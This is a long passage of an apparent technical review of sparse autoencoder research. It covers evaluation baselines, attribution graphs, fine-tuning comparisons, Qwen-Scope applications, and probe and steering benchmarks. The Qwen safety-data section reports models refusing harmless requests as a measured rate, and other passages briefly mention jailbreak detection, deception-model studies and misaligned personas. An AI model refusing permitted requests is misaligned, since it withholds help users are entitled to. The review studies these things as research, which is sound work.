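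No single baseline matches the trained SAEs on every measure, so the paper's abstract is too strong in saying that the baselines match them. The abstract's probing figure comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and its RAVEL figure from the soft-frozen one. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Each version had only three seeds, so real differences could easily have gone undetected in the remaining comparisons.

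The decoder baselines are also less random than they sound. A soft-frozen direction can satisfy the constraint as 0.8r + 0.6f, where r is its random start and f is a real feature perpendicular to r, and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. However, tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the maximum similarity with such a feature to about 0.31, reduced the RAVEL score only to 0.68. A little learning in the decoder seems to be enough for most of that score.

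A frozen decoder, meanwhile, leaves the encoder free to learn, and some measures look only at the encoder. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope dictionary, so that each latent had another latent's direction:

| | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Label score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
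| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Probing and label scores did not reveal that every direction was wrong. The frozen encoder is the more informative baseline for these measures, and it did clearly worse than the trained dictionary.

RAVEL does depend on the decoder, but it isn't always informative. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target fact (0) and success at preserving the others (1). The edits may therefore have had almost no effect with any of these dictionaries.

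### What a tie with a random control means

If a dictionary and a random control get the same score, that score isn't evidence that the dictionary found the model's features, because the control got it without finding them.

Two dictionaries with the same score are not necessarily equally good. Suppose that half of a trained model's latents fire on single words and have label scores of 0.9, while the other half track broader concepts and score 0.8, for an average of 0.85. A random model whose latents all fire on single words or fragments could have the same average, even though none of them track broader concepts. A tie counts against a dictionary only if a better one would have scored higher on the measure, which is doubtful for several of these measures. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.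 Heap and colleagues likewise don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Beating the control is a minimum requirement. It shows that training added something, but the latents could still split or merge the model's features in the wrong places. The size of the gap also matters. If guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test above, random weights achieve about two thirds of the original dictionary's advantage over guessing. With thousands of random latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept.

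Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE design should train the three restricted versions alongside it, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap for each measure separately.

Better measures are harder to validate. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) compares activations on pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject, so it doesn't need a language model as judge. The main evidence for it is a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's label scores, obtained after tuning one weight in the formula to maximise the agreement. This is weak support, because label scores barely separated Chanin's four very different dictionaries.

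For now, the larger probing test and RAVEL's average score seem the best available measures besides reconstruction. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses sparse probing and RAVEL to compare a new method, trained on 50 million tokens, with Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on 4 to 8 billion. A large gap on such tests would be informative, but it would take several training runs to tell whether a gap of one or two hundredths came from the method.

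## What have researchers done with the released suites?

Researchers have used the released suites to find out why a model behaves as it does, how it computes an answer, and what fine-tuning changed. The Qwen Team has also used its own suite to train models.

### The usual workflow

Most studies start by looking for candidate latents. The researchers either search the labels or run the model on texts with some property and on similar texts without it, then pick the latents whose activations differ most. They then read the feature pages to see what the candidates might represent. Finally, they strengthen or remove a latent and check whether the model's output changes as expected.

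The last step can rule out some of the candidates. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied how a model chooses between "is" and "are" after a subject such as "the men in the park". They worked mainly on Pythia-70M, with dictionaries they trained themselves. Some latents that marked plural nouns had no effect on the verb. Removing those that did have an effect made the model write singular verbs. The corresponding singular latents had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default.

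Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) write in *circuit-tracer* that plenty of work uses dictionaries, but that work connecting the latents into circuits and analysing them is "scarce". They blame the tools, which were complex and spread over several libraries. Their impression is the nearest evidence, as there seems to be no count of how many studies stop before this step.

### Entity recognition and hallucination

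When a user asks about a basketball player who doesn't exist, a chat model may reply that it has no information about the player or may invent an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found latents in Gemma 2 that influence which response the model gives.

They took players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete facts about each one. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the cases in between. They then applied Gemma Scope's dictionaries to the residual stream at the last token of each name, and gave every latent a score:

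score = (share of unknown entities on which it fires) − (share of known entities on which it fires)

To find a latent that works for every type of entity, they ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types. For example, if latent A scores 0.9 for players, films and cities but 0.1 for songs, and latent B scores 0.6 for all four, B ranks higher even though A has the higher average. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. Reversing the subtraction gives a latent for known entities. This procedure doesn't use labels, so a bad label can't affect the choice.

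The best latents were in the middle layers. The top unknown-entity latent for the 2B model fires on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented song title "Turquoise Submarine", while the top known-entity latent fires on the real names.

Ferrando and colleagues found these latents in the base model but tested them on the chat model, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. In 100 questions about unknown entities, they added a latent's direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the 2B model refuse almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction lowered the refusal rate slightly, and in one example the model invented an answer about a made-up player. They repeated the test with ten random latents, at the same layer and strength, to check whether any change of this size would cause refusals.

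The change was large, about twice the length of the model's normal activation, so it shows what the direction can do but not how much it does in ordinary use. In a test more informative on this point, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, for which they used Llama Scope.

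The latents seem to work partly through attention. When the model answers a question about a player, later attention heads attend to the name and copy facts from it, and they attend more to known names. Adding the unknown-entity direction to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the model has some knowledge of what it knows. But the latents could instead track something simpler, such as how common a name is, since the entities a model can recall facts about are usually famous. Random latents are also a weak control. A direction computed without an SAE, such as the average difference between activations on known and unknown names, might have worked as well.

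The same study looked for latents that predict mistakes. In a first-generation Gemma chat model, the best one separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In web text, it fires on phrases about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". These phrases suggest what the latent represents, but an AUROC of 0.73 is too low for a reliable warning of hallucinations.

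### Attribution graphs and the Dallas example

The attribution graphs mentioned earlier show how a model arrived at its next token on one prompt. They have four kinds of node:

- the tokens of the prompt
- each transcoder latent that fires, with a separate node for every token on which it does so
- the most likely next tokens
- error nodes, which stand for the difference between an MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction

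Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on a later one. For an edge from latent s to latent t, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a version of the earlier transcoder calculation that also covers paths through attention:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is how much one unit of that activation changes t's value before the firing rule. To calculate w, the software holds the attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values for this prompt. The value of t is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes, plus constants.

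Suppose a latent promoting "Austin" has a value of 5.0, ignoring the constants. A Texas latent with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.75 contributes 3.0. A latent for capital cities contributes 1.0, the token "Dallas" contributes 0.6 directly, and error nodes contribute the remaining 0.4. The Texas latent accounts for 60% of the value and the errors for 8%. If the errors accounted for 60%, the graph would leave most of the value unexplained.

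Hanna and colleagues made such a graph for Gemma 2 2B and the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They removed the nodes with little influence, read the examples for the rest, and grouped similar latents by hand. The result contained a group of Texas latents between "Dallas" and "Austin", consistent with the model first identifying the state and then its capital. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, point out that a graph for a similar prompt also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

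To test the middle step, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph for a prompt about Oakland and found the corresponding California latents. They then reran the Dallas prompt, setting the Texas latents to −4 times their normal activation and the California latents to 10 times their activation on the Oakland prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%. This is much better evidence than a fall in "Austin" alone, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. But with multipliers this large, the test doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the middle step rather than the shortcut.

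According to the paper, the team ran this experiment on a set of cross-layer transcoders it had trained itself, with 2.5 million latents. But the public Dallas graph on Neuronpedia is listed under Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders with 16K latents. A second example in the paper does use Gemma Scope. The prompt is the start of a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, and the graph has separate latents for basketball and Spanish. When the team set the Spanish latents to −2 times their normal activation, the model continued the sentence in English.

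One successful example could be a lucky choice, so Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 similar prompts for *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, half about US states and half about countries, and used Gemma Scope's transcoders throughout. GPT-5 mini described each latent and grouped the descriptions. It found a group for the middle step in 97 graphs. Two of the other graphs contained suitable latents that it had missed, and one had none left after minor nodes were removed. Setting the group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group raised it, even on prompts that the model had originally got wrong. These interventions are much gentler than those in the Dallas example, so they are better evidence of how the model normally uses these latents.

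Automation also makes it practical to search for unexpected behaviour. Labelling a graph by hand can take one or two hours, whereas Patel and colleagues spent between 5 and 60 cents per graph. They made graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model choose the ten most interesting, and found two worth reporting. In one, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". Latents for rivers were active although the text doesn't mention water, and the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. Confirming this would require an intervention, because the phrase could activate the river latents without those latents affecting the next word.

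Other researchers have begun to use the graphs as data. *CodeCircuit* (2026) builds them from Gemma Scope's transcoders to predict whether model-written code is correct, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses edits to facts to find where a graph represents those facts.

Lindsey and colleagues describe several limits of attribution graphs. Error nodes are often so prominent that they hide the part of the circuit a researcher wants to see. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show separate latents for particular combinations of inputs, so the transcoders may have broken one smooth structure into pieces. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph can't explain why a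 head attended to one token and not another.

Transcoders may not be necessary for this work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Anthropic's case studies using a model's own neurons and got similar results.

### What fine-tuning changes

Researchers can also compare a model before and after training by using the same dictionary to describe both versions. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, tried this on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned four copies, one each on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools, using 2,000 examples for each of the first three and 50 for the last. Chopra then used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for layers 7, 13 and 22 to describe each copy's activations on held-out examples.

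The raw activations seemed to change little, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 between the original and each copy. The latents changed much more. For logical inference, their similarity at layer 22 fell to 0.56 with the widest dictionary.

These two numbers are hard to compare. If two activations have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% of that length. Activations can also have a large constant part, which keeps their similarity high even when the rest changes. Latents have thresholds, so a small change can switch one off. Adding random changes of the same size to the activations and measuring how far the latents' similarity falls would be a useful control, but Chopra doesn't report one.

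To find which latents had changed, Chopra then calculated the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, and kept those that switched unusually many latents on or off. For each of these directions, Chopra looked up the Neuronpedia labels of the ten latents that switched most often. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the labels into seven categories, such as code, safety and reasoning.

The main finding is that safety training affects early layers more than the other tasks do, with 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But these totals come from lists of ten latents for each unusual direction. Safety training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, and the other tasks' totals follow the same pattern. The result therefore depends on how many directions passed a cut-off, not on how many latents changed. A difference between three directions and one is weak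 evidence for a general claim about safety training.

The category percentages have a similar problem. Code latents made up 40% of the list for logical inference at layer 22, which Chopra takes as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated abilities. But that is four latents out of ten, and nobody tested their automatic labels. The study also didn't intervene on the latents, so it doesn't show whether any of them affected what the fine-tuned models wrote.

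Safety researchers would like to use the same kind of comparison to find latents for a "persona", a general character that a model adopts, and to see whether harmful fine-tuning strengthens one. The dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from a project on misaligned personas are suitable for this. To show that a latent contributes to the bad behaviour, researchers would need to find that it becomes more active after the harmful training, that adding it to the original model produces the behaviour, and that removing it from the fine-tuned model reduces the behaviour. Some persona work doesn't use dictionaries. For example, Neuronpedia has a demo of an "assistant axis", a single direction in a 70B Llama model. The demo caps activation along this direction to make harmful and sycophantic replies less likely.

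### Qwen-Scope and model development

The Qwen Team published its suite with a set of applications, most of them for improving models. The team produced the results itself and compared only some of them with a method that doesn't use an SAE.

| Use | Result in *Qwen-Scope* | Comparison without an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | One latent removed stray Chinese text from an English reply; another changed a story's style to classical Chinese | None |
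| Language mixing | Replies with unwanted Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% (Qwen3 1.7B) and from 0.96% to 0.66% (8B) | Ordinary fine-tuning, alone and with reinforcement learning or a penalty |
| Repetition | Much less endless repetition in three Qwen3 models | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Benchmark redundancy | Rank correlation of 0.85 with redundancy calculated from models' scores | None |
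| Toxicity | F1 above 0.90 on English text | None |
| Safety data | 77.75% accuracy on harmful and harmless requests | Real data, and synthetic data made without target latents |

**Language mixing.** Models sometimes switch to Chinese, Russian or Korean for no reason. The Qwen Team looked for latents that are much more active on one of these languages than on all others. The Chinese latent's value rose over the last few tokens before an unwanted switch to Chinese. Subtracting its direction just before the switch reduced switching, while subtracting the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

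The team then added a penalty to fine-tuning, so that the finished model wouldn't need an SAE:

penalty = max(0, f − α)

Here f is the Chinese latent's value on text in another language, before the firing rule, and α is its usual value for that language. If α is −0.5 and f rises to 0.2, the penalty is 0.7. With a fixed limit of zero, the penalty would be only 0.2, and training would not penalize any rise below zero.

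For the 1.7B model trained on the larger dataset, this reduced unwanted Chinese from 81 replies in 10,000 to 22, compared with 53 for the best alternative. For the 8B model, it reduced the number from 96 to 66, but both alternatives reduced it to 70, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the SAE. The method beat the alternatives in 11 of the 12 settings listed, and reinforcement learning was slightly better in the other, although *Qwen-Scope* claims that the method is consistently better. General benchmark scores ranged from 2.9 points below those from ordinary fine-tuning to 2.4 points above.

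**Repetition.** A model occasionally repeats the same text endlessly. The Qwen Team looked for the latents involved by comparing activations on the first and last occurrence of the same repeated token. Strengthening these latents caused repetition, and weakening them reduced it. But they also fire when repetition is appropriate, such as when a model quotes the answer choices in a test, so penalising them could do harm.

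The team used them to produce bad examples instead. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely. Endless repetition seldom appears among these answers, so training does little to discourage it. The team therefore steered one answer in each group towards repetition. In all three models, repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Effects on other abilities were mixed. The 30B model gained 5.8 points on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 1.1 for ordinary training, while the 8B model lost 2.1 points on following instructions, compared with 0.6.

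This shows that adding repetitive answers helps, but not that an SAE is the best way to make them, since a simple program could copy part of an answer over and over. An earlier attempt to steer models towards *good* answers failed because steering couldn't supply the precise reasoning the tasks required and sometimes made the text less fluent.

**Benchmark redundancy.** A benchmark is redundant if a small part of it ranks models in the same order as the whole. Measuring this normally requires running many models. *Qwen-Scope* proposes a cheaper estimate based on the latents that fire on the last token of each question:

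redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

N is the number of questions, F is the number of different latents that the whole benchmark activates, and cₙ is the average share of those latents that n randomly chosen questions activate. Suppose a benchmark has four questions that all activate the same ten latents. Every cₙ is 1, so the score is 4/10 = 0.4. If each question instead activates ten latents that no other question activates, the shares are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the score is 2.5/40, or about 0.06.

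Across 17 benchmarks, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.85 with redundancy calculated from the scores of 26 model checkpoints. The number of questions affects both measures, so it could explain part of the correlation, but not all of it, since the mathematics benchmark GSM8K has fewer questions than MMLU-Redux and is more redundant on both measures. It would be useful to know how well size alone, or the similarity of the questions' wording, predicts redundancy.

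The same data can show overlap between benchmarks. MATH, a harder benchmark, activates 63% of GSM8K's latents, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. The Qwen Team suggests that a developer who uses MATH could drop GSM8K.

**Toxicity.** For each of 13 languages, the Qwen Team picked the latents that fired on toxic texts much more often than on clean ones. Their classifier labels a text toxic if any of these latents fires on it. In English, its F1 at the best layer was above 0.90 for both models tested. With a tenth of the labelled examples, it kept about 99% of its performance across the 13 languages. Latents chosen in English also worked fairly well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. Each prediction is easy to trace to a latent and a token. It is unclear whether an F1 of 0.90 is good for this dataset without results for a list of offensive words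 or an ordinary probe to compare it with.

**Safety data.** The last application uses latents to decide what training examples to write. A language model read the labels of latents in layer 30 of Qwen3 8B and chose those relevant to safety. The team gave priority to latents that no existing training example activated, generated requests and replies from their labels, and kept the examples that did activate them. The new examples covered 99.74% of the target latents, which isn't surprising, since the team had selected them for that purpose. The effect on the trained model is more informative:

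| Safety data used for training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic without target latents | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic with target latents | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Accuracy here is the average of two shares: harmful requests handled correctly and harmless requests handled correctly. With target latents, accuracy came close to the result for 120,000 real examples. But the whole gain came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests, and slightly more harmful requests succeeded. The Qwen Team describes this as a safety improvement, although the model mainly became more helpful.

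### How widely are the suites used?

No one seems to have published how many people or studies use the suites. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that Neuronpedia had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs. This shows interest soon after the tracing tools came out, but many of the graphs may be quick experiments by the same few people.

The published work on circuits relies heavily on Gemma 2 2B, partly because it is easy to run. When Hanna and colleagues released their library, Gemma 2 2B was the only model that users could trace for free on Google Colab. But it is a small model from 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues note that small models often show less interesting behaviour than the larger Claude model in Anthropic's original study. The open graphs have therefore mostly explained simple tasks, such as recalling a capital city.

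## Do dictionary features beat simpler methods at detection and steering?

In most direct comparisons so far, ordinary probes detect concepts at least as well as SAE latents, and a written instruction steers a model better than strengthening a latent does. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers choose and label the latents, and some early results probably made it look larger than it is.

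The encoder computes latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, but they could make a concept easier to find. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 weights to fit, and with only a few examples it can easily pick up accidental patterns. If a dictionary has already isolated the concept, a probe on a handful of latents has far fewer weights to fit. For steering, strengthening a latent that represents only one concept should change that concept and little else.

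To test this fairly, researchers have to give the simple methods the same labelled examples and tune them just as carefully. One of the simplest is the difference of means, which needs no training:

d = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it)

The dot product of an activation with d gives a detection score, and adding a multiple of d to the activation steers the model.

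### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with Llama Scope. For each task, they took the activation at the last token of every text, found the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those latents. They compared this with five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

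With this many methods and datasets, an SAE probe will sometimes get the best validation score by luck. The paper therefore considers someone who tries every method, keeps the one with the best validation score, and uses it on new data. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.91 on new data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 in validation and 0.89 on new data. This person picks the SAE probe and scores 0.02 lower on new data than they would have if it hadn't been an option.

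With up to 1,024 training examples, the SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it as an option slightly lowered the average result on new data. Ordinary probes do well with this much data, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tested harder conditions.

| Condition | What they changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
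| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with test texts unlike the training texts, for example in another language | Often worse |

In the last two conditions, validation scores predict test performance poorly, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

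One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French texts. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and silent on the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", does not indicate that its activity depends on the language.

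An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use a whole text instead of its last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets by taking each latent's highest value in the text. This raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the last-token baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when the researchers also gave the baselines the whole text, using a probe that learns which tokens to focus on, that share fell to 8.7%. They write in a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they found a stronger baseline.

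Weak baselines may not explain every positive result. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that another study, which favoured SAE classifiers, also compared them with last-token baselines, but used different data and classifiers. Nobody has matched the baselines, data and classifiers all at once.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom had built Gemma Scope, reported a similar result on a safety task. They tried to detect harmful requests, even in prompts containing a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training.

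The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful. For example, a user might quote a dangerous request but only ask the model to repeat it in capital letters.

A linear probe on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model had an AUROC of about 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of familiar kinds, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar kinds. The team had expected it to do better there, since a probe on a few meaningful latents should have less room to learn accidental patterns. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on real chat replies closed only about half the gap.

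The team also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions and measured their AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Compared with probes on the original activations, AUROC was 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from roughly one in 1,000 to about one in 20, so the dictionary had lost something that helps a probe generalise.

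It is unclear why the latents did so badly. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single latent for it. Or the model may represent it more simply, but the dictionary missed or distorted that representation. Either way, the linear probe is the better choice for a detector because it performs better and takes less compute.

The comparison leaves out how the latents helped find a flaw in the data. In an early version of the dataset, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions, and removed this and similar differences. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut.

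The team made basic SAE research a lower priority because of these results and other groups' negative findings on probing, steering and unlearning. It turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models built to show deception, and interpreting models that reason at length. Smith and colleagues still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour, but suspected the field had invested too much in them. Google nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. Its chat dictionaries use the fine-tuning approach that these experiments favoured.

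### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma Scope latents with more than ten other methods on detection and steering. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. For each layer, they sampled 500 latents and treated each one's Neuronpedia label as the concept to detect or promote. Methods that need training data got 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

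To test steering, they had each method promote a concept while the model responded to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method gets no credit for just repeating "dog". For each concept, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to calculate the score.

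| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model to detect or include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Learns edits to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes small added matrices | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Subtracts average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
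| SAE, by label | Uses the latent that has the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, by examples | Uses the latent that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Learns a direction that separates the examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Ignores the model's activations | 0.914 | – |

Averaged over the four layers, prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while SAE steering scored about 0.17 on both. Prompting may become even harder to beat as models get better at following instructions.

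The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the latents, so a direction that separates two kinds of text is not necessarily good for producing them. The high score for word counts suggests that the detection test was fairly easy. A language model wrote the positive examples and probably used obvious vocabulary for each concept.

AxBench paired concepts with latents by label, which made the SAE results worse. Suppose a latent fires on hot dogs and other street food but is labeled "dogs". AxBench would test whether it can detect text about the animal and steer output toward it, and the latent would fail at both. A difference of means computed from texts about dogs would not have this problem. The SAE score therefore depends on both the dictionary and the labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

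Most of the detection problem came from using labels to pair latents with concepts. Choosing latents with the training examples instead raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, not far below the best methods. It didn't improve steering, which fits the mismatch between latents' inputs and outputs described earlier. The pairing also helped the SAEs, because the benchmark took every concept from the dictionary's own list of labels and left out concepts for which the dictionary has no latent.

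### Choosing and labelling latents differently

Arad and colleagues replied that steering works much better with latents that have a high output score, which measures a latent's effect on the next token. The table compares their results on Gemma 2 9B with AxBench's.

| Method | Who ran it | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
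| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, all latents | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The selected latents appear to beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and to reach 87% of its score at layer 20. (Arad and colleagues report 90.7% of the best method's score, but that figure matches a comparison with LoRA.) However, they reran only the SAE method. Even without selection, the latents scored 1.5 times as high as in AxBench at layer 20 and 2.8 times as high at layer 31, perhaps because of different instructions or changes in the judge's ratings. The other methods might also have scored higher in a new run. The last two rows come from the same run, so they show the effect of selection more fairly.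 Prompting still scores about twice as high as the selected latents.

Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) changed the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with topics such as "baseball". For each latent in two Gemma Scope dictionaries, they calculated the share of tokens in each post on which the latent fired, then looked for the tag that this share predicted best. After removing rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept up to 50 latent–tag pairs per forum.

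On several forums, the average steering score was close to AxBench's figure for LoRA. Prompting had a higher overall score, but the latents nearly matched it on the concept rating alone, so the new labels described the latents' effects well. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests much of the improvement came from matching latents to topics more carefully. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the choice of latents mattered as well as the wording of the labels.

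The match with LoRA is weaker evidence than it seems. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers, and didn't train LoRA on their own topics. Those topics were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them than on Neuronpedia's labels. They also picked pairs for which the dictionary already had a good latent, which a user who starts with a concept may not find. Still, the experiment shows that Gemma Scope latents can do better than AxBench's low SAE score suggests.

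### Do the earlier results still hold?

Dictionary features seem to beat simpler methods at detection. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka, and found only a slight upward trend that could be due to chance. In October 2026, *Shaped SAEs* introduced another design, which beat existing SAEs on SAEBench's probing tasks but was only marginally better on the 113 datasets.

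*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested whether the encoder causes SAE latents' weak results. It replaced the encoder, which has to find the active latents in a single pass, with a slower search for the best sparse code for each activation. On Gemma 2 2B, this method beat a probe on the raw activations on six of eight datasets, but by only 0.2 percentage points on average. With three seeds, a difference this small could easily be noise. Latents from an ordinary SAE never beat the raw activations.

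The newer evidence on steering is more mixed. CLaS-Bench (Lamsiyah et al., 2026) tests whether steering can make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reply in a chosen language. Steering with the difference of means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the choice of layer may explain some of the gap. Together with the Stack Exchange results, this suggests that well-chosen latents can steer towards some topics about as well as light fine-tuning, but that simpler directions can do much better on other tasks.

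None of these comparisons used Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope. *Qwen-Scope* includes a toxicity classifier and steering examples but doesn't compare them with a probe or a prompt. Judging from the earlier tests, Gemma Scope 2's Matryoshka training and chat fine-tuning may narrow the performance gap with linear probes but probably won't close it.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these tests don't measure what SAEs do best. In detection and steering, the researcher already knows the concept and can collect examples of it, so a probe or prompt is an obvious choice. Neither helps much if the question is open-ended, such as what makes people click on a headline. An SAE can supply thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can check which ones predict clicks.

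Their main example is a method that Movva and others developed for this purpose. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selects the latents that best predict an outcome, and has a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or a language model asked directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

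Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm when researchers use it to generate hypotheses. Suppose a latent for protests misses 40% of the headlines about them. A detector that relied on it would miss those headlines every time, but the latent can still lead a researcher to hypothesize that protests matter. The researcher can then have a language model mark every headline about a protest and test the hypothesis without the latent.

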